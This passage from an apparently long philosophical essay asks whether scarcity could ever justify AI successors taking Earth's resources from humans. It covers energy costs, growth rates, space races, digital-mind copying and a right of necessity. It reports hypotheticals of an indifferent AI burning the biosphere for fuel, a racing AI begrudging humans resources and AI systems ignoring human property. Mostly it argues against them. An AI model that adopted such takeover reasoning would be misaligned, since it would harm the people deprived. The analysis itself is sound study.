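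Households can feel this in their bills. PJM, which runs the grid around Chicago and across much of the eastern United States, holds auctions to secure reserve power. Sherman (2026), in *Data centers and your electric bills*, written for an Illinois consumer group, reports that the auction price rose from $28.92 per megawatt-day for 2024–25 to $329.17 for 2026–27, and that PJM's market monitor blamed mainly data centres. Customers of the two big Illinois utilities now pay 29 to 50% more for their electricity supply than two years ago. EconoTimes' *MIT Paper Estimates Data Centers Raised U.S. Residential Power Rates 2.1%* (2026) reports a much smaller national effect. According to the IEA, prices rise where supply is tight because a large new customer forces the utility to build, but they can fall where there is spare capacity because the new customer helps pay for existing power stations.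 Poorer rural households have borne a disproportionate share of the costs, according to a study described in CBS News' *Rising energy costs from AI data centers land hardest* (2026).

The pattern is similar for water and land. UN University's *UN Scientists* (2026) projects that the electricity data centres use in 2030 will have a water footprint of 9.3 trillion litres, counting both cooling and power generation. That would cover the basic domestic needs of 1.3 billion people in Sub-Saharan Africa at about 20 litres a day each, but it is about a quarter of 1% of the fresh water people withdraw each year, mostly for farming. The land footprint will grow from 6,900 square kilometres in 2025 (Zawya, *AI to double data centre power and water consumption by 2030*) to more than 14,500, or about a ten-thousandth of the world's land. Even a small share of global water use can strain supplies in a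 dry region. In Querétaro, Mexico, data centres are drawing on water supplies during long droughts. In Uruguay, a company was planning a water-intensive data centre in 2023 when a drought emptied Montevideo's reserves and made the tap water unsafe to drink.

All of this competition is between human uses. UN University attributes 80 to 90% of AI's energy use to running finished models, mostly to answer people's requests. A family in Illinois that struggles with its bill is competing with other people who want answers, pictures and computer code, and with the companies that sell them. Someone may one day show that some of these systems have interests that matter, but nobody allocates power to them for that reason today. A government that wanted to protect the family could make data centres pay for the power lines and stations they need, as Sherman urges.

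The current shortages are still relevant to the early period because they show how little the ultimate supply matters in any given year. Ireland gets as much sunlight as it did in 2015. But developers lack grid connections, gas turbines and memory chips, and the IEA expects the memory shortage to last at least until the end of 2027. When supply in Ireland became tight, the grid operator stopped approving new data centres around Dublin until 2028. Existing customers kept their power while new ones had to wait.

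### Computers in orbit

On 25 November 2026 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which licenses American satellites, approved a plan by the rocket company SpaceX to launch up to a million satellites that would work as data centres. SpaceX must have the first in orbit by November 2033 and the last by November 2040 (Neenan, *FCC Approves SpaceX to Launch 1 Million Orbital Data Centers*, 2026). The approval is conditional, and the FCC left part of the application for later (EconoTimes, *FCC Conditionally Approves SpaceX Plan*, 2026). Similar projects include Google's Suncatcher and Project Sunrise, from the rocket company Blue Origin (Deccan Chronicle, *US Clears SpaceX to Launch One Million Orbital Data Centre Satellites*, 2026).

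If each satellite ran on 100 kilowatts, a million of them would use 100 billion watts, slightly less than the IEA expects all the world's data centres to use in 2030. That is half a per cent of present world energy use, so the complete constellation would be large compared with today's computing but tiny compared with today's industry. SpaceX may move much faster than the 2033 and 2040 deadlines require.

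The speed at which industry can move off Earth depends on how fast it can grow to build enough rockets, panels, radiators and chips, not on energy. A satellite that generated 100 watts per kilogram of its mass would take about a week to generate the minimum energy needed to lift it out of Earth's gravity. Even if rockets used fifty times that minimum, it would take only a year.

### How long growth takes to fill the Earth

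The world now uses about 2 × 10¹³ watts, and Earth receives 1.7 × 10¹⁷ watts of sunlight, or 8,500 times as much. Energy use would reach 1% of that sunlight, 85 times the present level, after about six and a half doublings, and would equal all of it after about thirteen. If energy use doubled every year, that would take about six and a half years and thirteen years.

If the energy came from reactors or orbital collectors, waste heat would already be a serious problem at the one-hundredth mark, and most further industrial growth would have to happen elsewhere to keep Earth comfortable.

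Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, argues that an economy could grow this fast once AI can do all the work that people do. He uses US government tables that record what each of 402 industries bought from the others in 2017. He replaces the workers in those tables with robots and chips, which are themselves products of the listed industries, and calculates the fastest rate at which such an economy could grow if it reinvested all its output. He finds that it would double about every year. If half the output went to people instead, it would double every 20 months, and if it gave up fossil fuels, doubling would take closer to two years than one.

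MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, reach similar rates with a simpler calculation. In their example, automated factories can build an equal number of new factories in two years, and three-quarters of them do so while the rest make other goods. The stock then grows by three-quarters every two years, so it doubles in about two and a half years. They think output might eventually double within months. Fruit flies, which have brains, digestion and working limbs, can double their total mass in less than a week.

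Current growth is much slower. Robot production now doubles about every three years, according to Epoch AI's *How fast could robot production scale up*, and a shortage of one type of precision gear would currently limit humanoid robot production to around 500,000 a year. World energy supply grew by 1.7% in 2025, and at that rate it would double in 41 years.

| Time to double | Basis for the figure | Years to 1% of Earth's sunlight | Years to all of it |
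|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | Output doubling within months, as MacAskill and Moorhouse think possible | 3 | 7 |
| 1 year | Binder, full reinvestment | 6 | 13 |
| 2 years | Binder, without fossil fuels | 13 | 26 |
| 2.5 years | MacAskill and Moorhouse's factory example | 16 | 33 |
| 3 years | Present growth in robot production | 19 | 39 |
| 41 years | Growth in world energy supply in 2025 | 260 | 540 |

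The fast rows leave out the slow start. Today's economy has few robots and few machines for making them, so Binder estimates that electricity generation would take about four years to double for the first time and another two to double again. If all energy followed that schedule and then doubled yearly, industry would reach the one-hundredth mark after about ten years. Some work might also resist automation. Binder answers that if people still had to do one task in twenty, production could grow twentyfold before it ran short of workers. But twentyfold growth is only 4.3 doublings, so on that assumption industry would stall at about a quarter of the one-hundredth mark unless people automated the remaining tasks, which Binder expects.

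MacAskill and Moorhouse calculate that collectors in space that caught a thousandth of the Sun's light and turned a tenth of it into useful work would supply over a billion times present energy use, which is 31 doublings from today's level. Armstrong and Sandberg estimate that machines starting from a small base on Mercury could take the planet apart in about 31 years. On these estimates, the early period might last from one to several decades, but it would last for centuries if industry kept to its present pace.

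Scarcity would be worst at the beginning. A decent standard of living for everyone takes about 5 × 10¹² watts, a quarter of what the world uses now. That would be 3% of the supply after three doublings and 0.3% at the one-hundredth mark. Binder thinks giving everyone the life of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's physical output, or between three and four doublings. The dangerous years are those before the first doubling or two, and he expects them to be uncomfortable. Investors would outbid everyone else for machinery and construction workers, and physical goods would become more expensive before they became cheap. People could go without necessities in those years even though there was enough to meet everyone's needs, because others had bought the resources to build robots.

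### Living things as fuel

The early period also gives an indifferent AI a reason to consume life on Earth. Soares, in the post about why AI would kill people, points out that the biosphere contains a great deal of energy, which is why animals eat plants and one another. He describes an AI that wants as much as possible of something else and cares nothing for living things. It could use both the biosphere and the Sun, and it would burn the biosphere as long as that yielded more energy than it spent on collecting it. The extra energy at the start would speed up its thinking, its designs or its probes, and the time saved would let it get to galaxies that would otherwise drift out of reach.

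Soares recalled, without recalculating it, that burning a square metre of biosphere yields about ten times as much energy as a day's sunlight on the same area. This is nearly right for land, where the ratio is about eight. Living things contain about 550 billion tonnes of carbon, mostly in land plants. That means roughly 1.1 trillion tonnes of dry matter, which would release about 2 × 10²² joules when burnt. Spread over the land, this is 130 million joules per square metre, compared with 16 million from a day's sunlight.

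The value of this fuel depends almost entirely on when it is burned. The biosphere holds enough energy to supply the world for about 30 years at the current rate of use. An industry using one-hundredth of Earth's sunlight would burn through it in four and a half months, and one using all of that sunlight would take 32 hours. The Sun gives off the same amount in 50 millionths of a second. The owner of a Dyson swarm would gain almost nothing by burning the forests, but for an AI at the start of its growth, they would be the largest store of ready fuel apart from coal, oil and gas.

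Even then it would gain only a little time. An industry that began at today's size and doubled every year would use 2 × 10²² joules in its first four and a half years. If it could turn every tree into useful work on the first day, without waste, it might skip those years, but no more. In practice it would gain far less, because it would have to cut, dry and carry a trillion tonnes of matter and build power stations to burn it. The world's proved coal reserves hold about as much energy as the biosphere, and the mines and power stations already exist. Burning coal would seriously damage the climate, but solar panels and nuclear reactors would not, and Binder finds that an economy relying on those would still grow quickly.

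An AI with these alternatives does not need the biosphere, and Soares does not suggest that it would. Like Yudkowsky in his argument about sunlight, he predicts what an indifferent agent would do without justifying it. An argument from need based on his prediction would face a further difficulty, because the AI would not be sharing the biosphere as the Fs share the waterhole with the Gs. The Fs and Gs both survive, but burning the biosphere would leave humans without food and, in time, without oxygen.

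### What it costs to wait

People who discuss whether an AI would spare humans often measure the burden of doing so by the sunlight that reaches Earth, which is less than half a billionth of the Sun's output. In one online debate, two participants agreed that this measure is misleading because nobody has to give up that light until a Dyson swarm exists to catch it. One of them argued that most of the burden would come early, in keeping humans alive and reasonably content while the AI was still becoming capable.

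A simple model estimates how much sparing humans would delay industry's early growth. Suppose that growth depends on the energy left over after human needs, and that humans receive 5 × 10¹² watts forever. Industry then starts with three-quarters of the energy it would otherwise have. This puts it log₂(4/3), or about 0.42, of a doubling time behind, and the delay stays constant as industry grows. If industry doubled every year, the delay would be about five months.

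Ord's work implies that about three galaxies a year, on average, pass permanently out of our reach because space is expanding. A five-month delay therefore loses about one galaxy out of 20 billion. The average galaxy within range has about 50 billion stars. The participants in the debate were right about the timing, because the early loss from sparing humans is around a hundred billion billion times as large as the later gift of half a billionth of one star's light.

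Keeping Earth habitable as well as feeding its people would mean losing more galaxies, since industry might have to pause at the heat limit until it could expand in space. A ten-year pause would lose 30 galaxies. A century would lose 300, or 0.0000015% of the reachable total, and ten thousand years would lose 30,000, which is less than 0.002%. The percentages would be similar for slower ships, which could reach fewer galaxies and would lose correspondingly fewer each year.

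The absolute numbers look very different. Bostrom's 2003 article *Astronomical Waste*, on the effects of delaying space settlement, estimates that the Virgo Supercluster, the region of galaxies around our own, could support about 10²³ people with biological bodies. Each second of delay would then lose the potential for about 10¹⁴ human lives. At that rate, delaying industry by five months to provide for humans would lose more than a billion trillion potential lives. The number would be far larger if people ran on computers.

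Bostrom concluded that this is a reason to put safety before speed, though an advocate of displacement might take it as a reason to hurry. Because galaxies last for billions of years, someone who wants to maximise the total of good lives should care far more about whether settlement happens than how soon. Bostrom estimated that reducing the risk of permanent failure by one percentage point would justify a delay of more than ten million years. Ord's figures support this, since a ten-million-year delay loses about 0.15% of the reachable galaxies. The same reasoning favours sparing humans. Leaving them one galaxy in 20 billion is so small a loss that war with them would be the worse choice if it had even a one-in-a-billion chance of ruining the whole project. Soares would reply that leaving humans alone is also risky, because people who have built one superintelligence might build another, but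 that argument concerns rivals, not a need for fuel, food or power.

The delay also deprives nobody, although the lost galaxies are probably the largest opportunity cost anyone has calculated. The people in Bostrom's calculation do not exist, and if settlement starts five months later, most of them never will. Someone who thinks we ought to create as many happy lives as possible can count this as a great loss, but Waldron's waterhole principle protects people who are already on the plain.

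### When a delay becomes a need

The judgement changes if digital minds already exist and will be deleted unless they get power. They would be as real as the Fs, and a promise of abundance in 2060 would not help them.

An early shortage of the kind the supersession argument requires is possible, but only if someone creates billions of minds that need a lot of power before building the means to run them. If each mind needed 600 watts, as a person living decently does, a billion of them would take 18% of the electricity that the world generated in 2025. Ten billion would need nearly twice the entire supply, and Binder estimates that the first doubling takes four years. During those years there would be too little electricity for everyone's basic needs, however much solar energy was available on Earth and in space. If each mind needed only a hundredth as much, ten billion could run on about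 the power that data centres use now.

Digital minds have an advantage over people in a shortage because they can be paused. A person without food dies within weeks, and nobody knows how to pause a human life until food arrives. An operator who cannot power a digital mind can save its complete state to a drive or tape, which keeps data for years without electricity, and restart it later. To the mind, the gap might be like a night under anaesthetic. The operator therefore does not have to choose between running a mind and destroying it. The first urgent needs are storage, which is very cheap, and a reliable promise to restart.

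That answer is incomplete. A mind could reasonably distrust the promise, since the company that made it might go bankrupt or find a newer model more profitable. It might also have friends, work or children that would change without it, so it could wake unharmed from a twenty-year pause and still have lost most of what it cared about. Some minds might regard any interruption as death. If so, or if nobody will pay for storage, the minds have a real claim on power humans are now using. That claim is strongest against uses no human needs, such as heating a swimming pool, and weakest against a hospital or a family's heating in winter, because people cannot be switched off and restarted.

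Such a claim is also temporary. If supply met only half the need, one doubling would close the gap. At the faster rates in the table, that takes between six months and three years, and Binder's estimate from a cold start is about four years. If energy supply kept growing only at its 2025 rate, it would take 41 years. Minds that had been waiting would then get their power, and any human who had given some up could have it back. Until then, people might have to live less comfortably and share what they had through some form of rationing. Even a long shortage could not justify keeping Earth once the new power stations were running.

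## Checking for scarcity made by races and by copying minds

New power stations end a shortage only if demand grows more slowly than supply. Demand could keep growing even in a civilisation with the whole Solar System to draw on, because rivals could spend everything they have on getting ahead of one another and digital minds could copy themselves until the supply ran out.

### How a small lead grows

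An online analysis divides competition in space into three stages. In the first, one state, company or AI system might win control of Earth, through the most capable AI or through machines that build copies of themselves. If nobody does, someone might win control of the Solar System by building a Dyson swarm first. If several groups end up sharing the Sun, the contest moves to other stars. The author guesses that the first stage will settle about 70% of the long-term future, the second about 30%, and the third almost nothing, because by then there would be too many powerful groups for one to beat the rest.

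A small lead can decide such a contest because industry builds more industry. Suppose two rivals both double in size every year and one starts a year earlier. The early starter is always twice as big, so it ends up with two-thirds of the material within reach once the two have used it all. With a five-year lead, it would be 32 times as big and end up with 97%. If industry doubled every month, a five-month lead would have the same effect.

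In the online analysis's model of a Dyson swarm, the first builder's collectors cover about 80 times their original area after four years. The analysis estimates that if the first builder began with $500 million, a rival starting four years later would need $40 billion to catch up. The lead could also go unnoticed for a long time. In Armstrong and Sandberg's plan for Mercury, the machines mine 99% of the material in the last four of 31 years.

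Doubling at equal rates only preserves the leader's advantage, but the leader may have ways to increase it. Avi Parrack and Tom Davidson discuss several in a November 2026 podcast from Forethought, a research group that studies the effects of advanced AI. SpaceX could give the United States about 99% of the world's launch capacity once its Starship rocket is in regular use. Whoever industrialises space first gets the best orbits, more chances to learn from mistakes, and material that nobody has to lift from Earth. The leader might "pull up the ladder" by shooting down rivals' rockets. A builder could also shade a rival's solar collectors by putting its own closer to the Sun. According to the Belfer Center's *New Space Race*, the United States and China are already competing to reach the Moon's south pole, which probably has water ice, and arriving first could bring influence over who uses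 it later.

One side may not get so far ahead. Parrack and Davidson also discuss how rivals could respond by jamming, hacking or striking launch sites, and Parrack expects the United States to build the means to lock others out but not use them. One commenter on the analysis argued that because a head start would be decisive, no group with the technology would let another start a year early. Another thought that developing factories able to run themselves in deep space would take a research effort larger than the Apollo programme, and that nobody could hide it.

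### Burning the commons

In *Burning the Cosmic Commons* (1998), the economist Robin Hanson asks what a race to colonize the stars would do to their resources. He treats space as mostly empty, with scattered "oases" such as stars. A ship, which he calls a seed, lands at an oasis, grows a colony and launches more seeds. Nobody enforces property rights in empty oases, because it is hard to police seeds that travel at a large fraction of the speed of light, so each oasis goes to whoever arrives first.

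Hanson does not assume that the colonists are greedy. Some colonies might stay to enjoy their star while others leave as soon as they can. After enough generations, though, only descendants of the fastest-moving colonists remain at the leading edge, whatever the first settlers valued.

He then works out how colonists at the edge behave. Let N be the number of seeds a colony launches, and A the number it must launch for one to survive the flight. Each colony founds N/A new ones on average. If N/A were ten, a colony could launch earlier, with a tenth as many seeds, and still replace itself. Its descendants would pull ahead, and the others would have to launch earlier too or fall behind, until N/A fell to one. A colony at the edge therefore turns everything it has grown into seeds, and on average one of them survives to start again.

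These colonists would also devote many resources to protecting their seeds. If one seed in a million survives a flight, halving the danger at every point along the way raises the odds a thousandfold, to one in a thousand.

Hanson compares the result to a wildfire that burns the kindling and leaves most of the thick trunks. Colonists in a hurry would ignore resources that are slow to yield a return, which might include most of a star's light, since building the collectors could take too long. The race makes resources that support fast growth scarce but leaves vast amounts of everything else, so anyone content to grow slowly could live on the rest.

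Hanson's model is less encouraging about the place where a race begins. In two versions, colonists leave in earnest only after growth at home has slowed. If that held for the Solar System, racers would first use up whatever supports fast growth here, and Earth has more of that than anywhere else they could reach quickly. Hanson applies the result to the first colonists only tentatively, because selection would not have had time to act on them.

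In *Space races*, Anders Sandberg (2018) doubts that racers would burn so much. He points out that Hanson's colonists make short hops, so many generations compete, whereas probes that flew straight to distant galaxies would produce few generations. He also calculates that if a group turns a fraction f of its mass into probes and converts the rest, without waste, into the energy to launch them, the probes travel at √(1 − f²) times the speed of light. With half the mass in probes, they reach 87% of the speed of light. With a tenth, they reach 99.5%, but there are only a fifth as many. At high enough speeds, dust and gas destroy the probes, so more energy stops helping. Sandberg concludes that the energy used for speed would be very small compared with what the settlers could reach.

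He does not conclude that a race would be harmless. If two groups start together and can see each other's plans, the one with more resources can take everything by sending faster probes to every place the other has chosen. The weaker group's best hope is to surprise the stronger one. In one example, a group with 80% of the Solar System's resources reaches a target 200 light years away in 240 years, while its rival needs about 360. But the rival can arrive after 214 years if it first settles nearby stars and uses their resources for a faster launch. Even a strong leader would therefore have reason to worry about what its rival was doing.

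### Why a racer might grudge humans a small share

Giving every human a decent life delays an industry growing alone by about five months, but an industry with a rival can lose a large share of the Solar System by doing the same. Suppose two AI-run economies each control 9.5 × 10¹² watts, half of the power the world now uses, and both double every year. If one of them supplies all of the 5 × 10¹² watts that humans need, it has 4.5 × 10¹² left to grow with, less than half as much as the other. When the two have used up the Solar System, the one that provided for humans holds 32% of it. If Sandberg is right about unequal rivals, it may lose the race for the galaxies too.

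A racer could therefore begrudge humans the resources they live on even if it had no ill will towards them. But 32% of the Sun's output is more than 6 trillion times present world energy use, so the poorer economy would still have far more than its members needed. It would lack first place, which is a positional good.

The two economies could also each supply half of what humans need. Both would then start with 7 × 10¹² watts and finish with half the Solar System, a few months later than otherwise. Supporting humans is a disadvantage in a race mainly because one side may have to do it alone.

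Once large swarms of solar collectors existed, the sunlight reaching Earth would be too little to decide the race. Earth's rock might still matter, because Earth contains about half the mass of the four rocky planets, and a racer short of building material could badly want it. That motive would resemble the Fs' greed before the drought.

### Whether safety from a rival is a need

A racer might reply that it wants to be ahead only to survive, since a rival far enough ahead could destroy it. This argument is serious, because few needs are more basic than staying alive, and Hume thought self-preservation could override property after a shipwreck. Suppose the Fs have plenty of water, but their neighbours the Hs plan to kill them, and the only stones good enough for a wall are the ones lining the Gs' waterhole. It would be unfair to call the Fs greedy for wanting those stones.

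But the Fs' complaint is mainly against the Hs. The Gs have done nothing to endanger anyone, and they need safety as much as the Fs do. If fear of a third party entitled the Fs to take what the Gs live on, the Gs would have good reason to fear the Fs. The same rule would then entitle the Gs to strike first, and everyone on the plain would be entitled to rob everyone else.

The scarcity of safety also depends on whether attack is easier than defence. If a group is safe only while it is stronger than its rivals, safety is a positional good, and no supply of energy can make two rivals safe at once. If a weaker group can hold off a stronger one, both can be safe, and safety becomes an ordinary need that can be met.

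The online analysis includes a guess that a civilisation could protect its Dyson swarm with a fifth, or even a twentieth, of the energy that attackers from another star would have to spend. The defenders can put clouds of debris in the way and repair damage, while attackers 100 light years away would have to wait at least a century after a strike landed to learn whether it had worked. If attackers need five times as much energy as defenders, the economy with 32% of the Solar System would be safe from its rival, which is only about twice as strong. But the estimate is for stars that are light years apart. Within the Solar System, a laser would arrive in minutes or hours, and defence might be much harder.

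Safety can therefore be a real need, but it would justify taking from humans only in narrow circumstances. The racer would have to face destruction, have no other defence and no prospect of an agreement, and be able to change the outcome by taking what humans hold. The last condition is plausible in the early period, when almost all industry is on Earth. Even then, the racer could claim only what it needed for defence. Governments at war requisition private ships and buildings, but they usually pay for them and return them.

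### Agreeing on shares in advance

Under the Outer Space Treaty of 1967, no state may appropriate outer space, the Moon or any other celestial body by claiming sovereignty, "by means of use or occupation, or by any other means". *Star Wars*, an essay from the left-wing British think tank Common Wealth, describes a fierce dispute over whether this applies to private owners and to material already extracted. Until recently, most people took the treaty to forbid all appropriation, because private property rights depend on states to guarantee them. But a 2015 American law lets companies own what they mine in space, and Japanese and American probes have brought home pieces of asteroids with little objection.

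The treaty does not settle who may use the Sun. A company that surrounded the Sun with collectors could argue that it was using sunlight and claiming no territory. States must act in space with due regard for one another's interests, so a country whose fields went dark would have grounds to complain. But the treaty set up no court to hear the case, and any party can leave with a year's notice. The treaty binds states and makes them responsible for what their companies do, so AI successors that answered to no state would fall outside it.

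Rivals could agree on shares before they know who will win. Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) describes a case where the United States and China each control 10 units of resources. Without a deal, each has an even chance of ending up with 10,000 units or with 1. If each cares about orders of magnitude, so that going from 10 units to 100 is worth as much as going from 100 to 1,000, the gamble is worth as much to each as a guaranteed 100 units (√(10,000 × 1)). A deal could instead give each side 5,000, which is fifty times as much. Even the stronger side would accept an equal split unless its chance of winning were above about 92%.

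The same calculation applies to an AI system bargaining with humans. If the AI had a 99% chance of winning and the same preferences, it would give up almost 9% of everything to remove the remaining risk, and humans need far less than that. But it would make the offer only while humans could still win or do serious damage. Forethought compares such deals to insurance, which a homeowner has to buy before lightning strikes the house.

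Keeping the two sides to the bargain is the hardest part, because a side that pulls ahead gains by breaking it. Forethought suggests that the two powers could grow in step, so that neither could win with a single betrayal, or could jointly build an AI-controlled force to enforce the terms. A deal that covered only 20 years at a time could also be easier to reach. The Antarctic Treaty of 1959 allowed for a review after 30 years, partly because nobody knew what the continent was worth. But either side might build decisive weapons in secret, and a side that expected to renegotiate might race to be stronger by then.

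Early deals also risk people agreeing to something before they understand it. Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* recommends delaying decisions about space and making any new global arrangements explicitly temporary. 80,000 Hours' *Space governance* argues that serious delay may need more international agreement than is achievable, and that it is more promising to settle in advance how to allocate property and resolve disputes. This disagreement matters less for Earth than for the galaxies. Guaranteeing that humans keep Earth and its sunlight would tie up almost none of the Sun's output, so later generations would lose little if the guarantee proved to be a mistake.

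### Permanent inequality

The AI Futures Project's 2026 scenario *AI 2040: Plan A* describes how the American and Chinese governments might delay superintelligence until 2040. In its epilogue and a supplement on space governance, people receive sellable claims to distant resources, and settlers must obey a few universal rules, such as bans on slavery and torture.

One critic, writing online, objects that the rich would buy up the claims. The distribution of wealth when advanced AI arrived would then become permanent, leaving most people in an underclass, though a rich one by today's standards. Something similar happened in Russia in the 1990s. Forethought recounts that the government gave every citizen vouchers for a share of the national wealth, and most people, struggling with hyperinflation, sold them almost at once for very little. The critic adds that people who expect the division to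 be final will take reckless risks to get rich before it happens.

The critic has two remedies. One is to ban people from selling their claims, as many countries ban the sale of votes and organs. The other is to allocate everything within 1,000 light years now and leave each further shell, 1,000 light years thick, for later generations to distribute. If stars were spread evenly, the second shell would hold seven times as much as the first and the tenth would hold 271 times as much, so an unfair first round would affect only a small part of the whole.

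The critic thinks more than luxury is at stake because more resources allow a longer life, so someone with a thousand galaxies could live roughly a thousand times as long as someone with one. That would be a powerful complaint if justice requires equal shares, but it is a much weaker claim of need, since the owner of a single galaxy could still outlive the stars. The complaint also gives neither owner a reason to take Earth from the people living on it.

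### An enforcer on every ship

A division would still have to be enforced somehow. If settlers seized an occupied galaxy, the neighbours might not hear of it for millions of years. The AI 2040 supplement briefly suggests putting an AI "nightwatchman" on every ship sent to settle another star, and Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026) develops the idea. The name comes from Nozick's term for a state that only protects people from force and enforces their contracts.

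The nightwatchman would be stronger than anyone in its colony. It would stop ships from leaving without a copy of itself and block launches that wasted resources on racing. It would also prevent settlers from seizing others' territory, causing suffering on a vast scale or using technologies that could destroy other civilisations. Otherwise it would let settlers govern themselves, and it could shut down once the expansion of space had put the colonies permanently out of one another's reach. Its duties could easily include enforcing a rule that protects Earth.

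Forethought acknowledges that the plan could lock in bad rules for a very long time. A flaw shared by all the nightwatchmen would endanger every colony at once, but making them different would raise the chance that one of them fails. They would also have to watch industry closely, which many people would see as an attack on their freedom. Forethought would probably oppose the plan without strong guarantees that the nightwatchmen would do nothing but enforce the narrow rules.

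A more basic doubt is whether AI systems would respect human property at all. Another essay posted online argues that property depends on force. The Aztecs had gold and the Spanish had better weapons, so the Spanish took the gold. AI systems might respect one another's property to avoid damaging fights, but humans would not be part of that arrangement, just as dogs that mark trees are not part of human property law.

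A commenter replied with a result from the biologist John Maynard Smith. Two animals that want the same territory can each fight or give way. If a serious fight would harm an animal more than the territory would benefit it, animals that always fight injure one another, and those that always yield lose territory to them. A population does better with the convention that the first to arrive fights and the newcomer yields. Wolf packs, for example, keep to strict boundaries. The commenter suggested that AI systems might leave human property alone because taking it would weaken the convention among themselves.

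This reply is only partly convincing. The convention is stable because either side can hurt the other, and humans might be unable to hurt a superintelligence. In that case, the convention would protect humans only if the AI systems saw an attack on humans as a sign that none of their own holdings were safe. Still, a seizure that nobody could stop would not show that humans no longer had a right to what was taken.

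### Copying outruns any frontier

A race for resources could end with an agreement or a winner, but digital minds could use up the supply by copying themselves even without rivals.

Suppose settlers spread outward from the Sun in all directions at a constant speed v. After t years they have reached a volume of (4/3)π(vt)³, so if resources are spread evenly, the supply grows as t³. Sandberg uses the same rule for the space civilisations settle. The yearly increase is proportional to 3t², and dividing this by t³ gives a growth rate of 3/t. The speed cancels out, so faster ships give a larger supply at any given time but the same percentage growth. After 300 years the supply grows by 1% a year, and after 3,000 years by 0.1%.

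A population that grows by a fixed percentage each year will eventually outgrow this supply, however small the percentage. This includes the human population, which is now growing by slightly less than 1% a year. If that rate continued, the population would be growing faster than the supply after three or four centuries.

The shortage would take much longer to arrive because the initial surplus is so large. Suppose 8 billion digital minds use 600 watts each, and their number grows by 1% a year while settlers spread at the speed of light. Sandberg puts the density of stars near the Sun at about 0.004 per cubic light year. If that held everywhere and every star were as bright as the Sun, the minds would need all the starlight within reach after about 5,400 years. With dimmer stars or slower ships, this would happen a few hundred years sooner. With growth of 0.1% a year, it would take roughly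 ten times as long.

Digital minds could multiply far faster than that, because copying one takes only as long as copying its data and finding a computer to run it. Starting from 8 billion, they would need the Sun's entire output after 46 doublings. All the reachable galaxies together give off 10²⁰ times as much light as the Sun, but that would allow fewer than 70 further doublings.

Shulman and Bostrom give the example of a government that promises every individual a basic income. Human birth rates make that affordable, but digital minds could exhaust any budget by making copies that were each entitled to the payment. In the 100-unit world, suppose the income is one unit, just enough to live on. The two humans and eight digital minds need 10 units in total. If every digital mind copies itself each round, there are 128 after four rounds, and the promised incomes exceed the 100 units available.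 If only one of the eight and its copies did this, the incomes would exceed 100 units after seven rounds.

The shortage could therefore arise even if most minds limited their copying. Hanson's reasoning about the frontier applies here too, since whichever lineage copies itself most will make up more and more of the population. The power supply would limit the number of running minds, which would rise until each had barely enough power, with any further copies kept in storage. Hanson (2008) argues in *Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier* that how our descendants use their environment will depend on how strongly they coordinate during a crucial era. An agreement to limit copying would have to bind everyone, like an agreement to stop racing, so the nightwatchmen might have to enforce it as well.

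Copying could also defeat schemes for dividing space fairly. A commenter on the proposal to distribute space in shells pointed out that people could claim more by cloning themselves, and suggested counting a person and their clones as one claimant. This is reasonable for a copy made a minute ago, which has had almost no experiences of its own. But two copies that have lived apart for fifty years, with different friends and memories, are hard to regard as one individual.

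### Whether scarcity of one's own making counts

An advocate for AI successors could accept that the minds caused the shortage and still appeal to Waldron's stranded children. A newly copied mind is as blameless as those infants, and if it will suffer or be deleted without power, its need is as real.

Even if digital minds caused the shortage themselves, that would not by itself defeat their claim to a share, because Waldron's Gs must share even with the intruders. Human societies similarly feed the children of reckless parents, and usually the parents too.

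The Fs could not support their children because their own waterhole had dried up, but a maker of digital minds may still hold a great deal. If the eight digital minds in the 100-unit world filled it with copies, those copies could call on the 90 units their makers held before calling on the humans' 10. Strangers would owe the copies help only if their makers could not provide enough.

The Fs' children were also already there. Nobody is wronged by not being created, so stopping someone from making a billion copies deprives the copies of nothing. For Waldron, the prospect that an injustice will later be superseded does not excuse it. Similarly, new minds would have a claim once they existed, but that does not permit anyone to make them in order to acquire the claim. Because they would have such a claim, there is reason to prevent their creation until someone has provided for them.

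The problem gets worse if new claimants can be made repeatedly. Families on the plain have children slowly, and the Gs could share with one stranded generation and still have water. A maker able to produce claimants at will could take the whole waterhole by adding more children each time the Gs finished dividing it. No one's holdings would be safe under such a rule, including those of other digital minds. A lineage that copied itself slowly would lose everything to one that copied itself quickly, so most digital minds would have as much reason as humans to reject the rule.

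One solution is to require makers to set aside enough for each new mind before they create it. In the 100-unit world, there could then be up to 90 digital minds at one unit each, and the humans would keep their 10 units. If the digital minds wanted richer lives, they could choose to have fewer members. The same rule could apply to humans whose numbers outgrew their resources. It would not help minds already made in breach of it, who would be blameless and still need power. If their makers had nothing left, other people would have to decide how much to give them.

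## What a real shortage would permit

Suppose that digital minds exist and will suffer or die without power, that their makers have nothing left to give, and that the only supply within reach belongs to humans. Governments could limit the creation of new minds, transfer some of what richer people own, or ration everyone. They could also make humans share power stations and land with digital minds, move some humans elsewhere, or remove humans from Earth. Justifying the first few of these measures does not by itself justify removing humans from Earth.

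### The right of necessity

Theologians and lawyers have long argued about a smaller version of this problem, in which a starving person takes someone else's bread. In the thirteenth century, Thomas Aquinas held in the *Summa Theologiae* that people divide up the earth's goods to meet human needs, and that this division must not prevent anyone from meeting an urgent and obvious need. When nothing else will help, a person may take what they need, openly or secretly, without committing theft. Someone else may take it on their behalf, so on this view a government or charity could act for digital minds that could not act for themselves.

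Hugo Grotius, a Dutch jurist, set firmer limits in *On the Law of War and Peace* (1625). He reasoned that the people who first created private property would have wanted to depart as little as possible from natural fairness, so in extreme need the old right of common use revives. When food runs low on a voyage, for example, everyone aboard must add what they have to a common store. But people in need must first try every other option, including asking the owner or a magistrate. They may not take from an owner in equal need, because possession then gives the owner the better claim. They must restore what they took if they can.

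The philosopher Alejandra Mancilla applies the idea to global poverty in *The Right of Necessity* (2016). She argues that people who cannot subsist may take, use or occupy other people's property if the need is basic, they have no better option, and they do not override interests as important as their own. Her version covers people who are poor year after year as well as castaways, which is relevant here because a shortage of power could also last for years.

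Taken together, these accounts suggest five conditions:

- The claimant lacks something necessary to live, or to live decently.
- The claimant has no other practicable way to get it.
- The owner is not in equal need of it.
- The claimant takes no more than the need requires.
- The claimant restores it, or makes good the loss, where possible.

The Fs can satisfy the condition about equal need even though the Gs in the drought are thirsty too. The condition applies to each bucket, not to the whole waterhole, and the Gs need only some of the water. The Fs may therefore draw the buckets that the Gs can live without.

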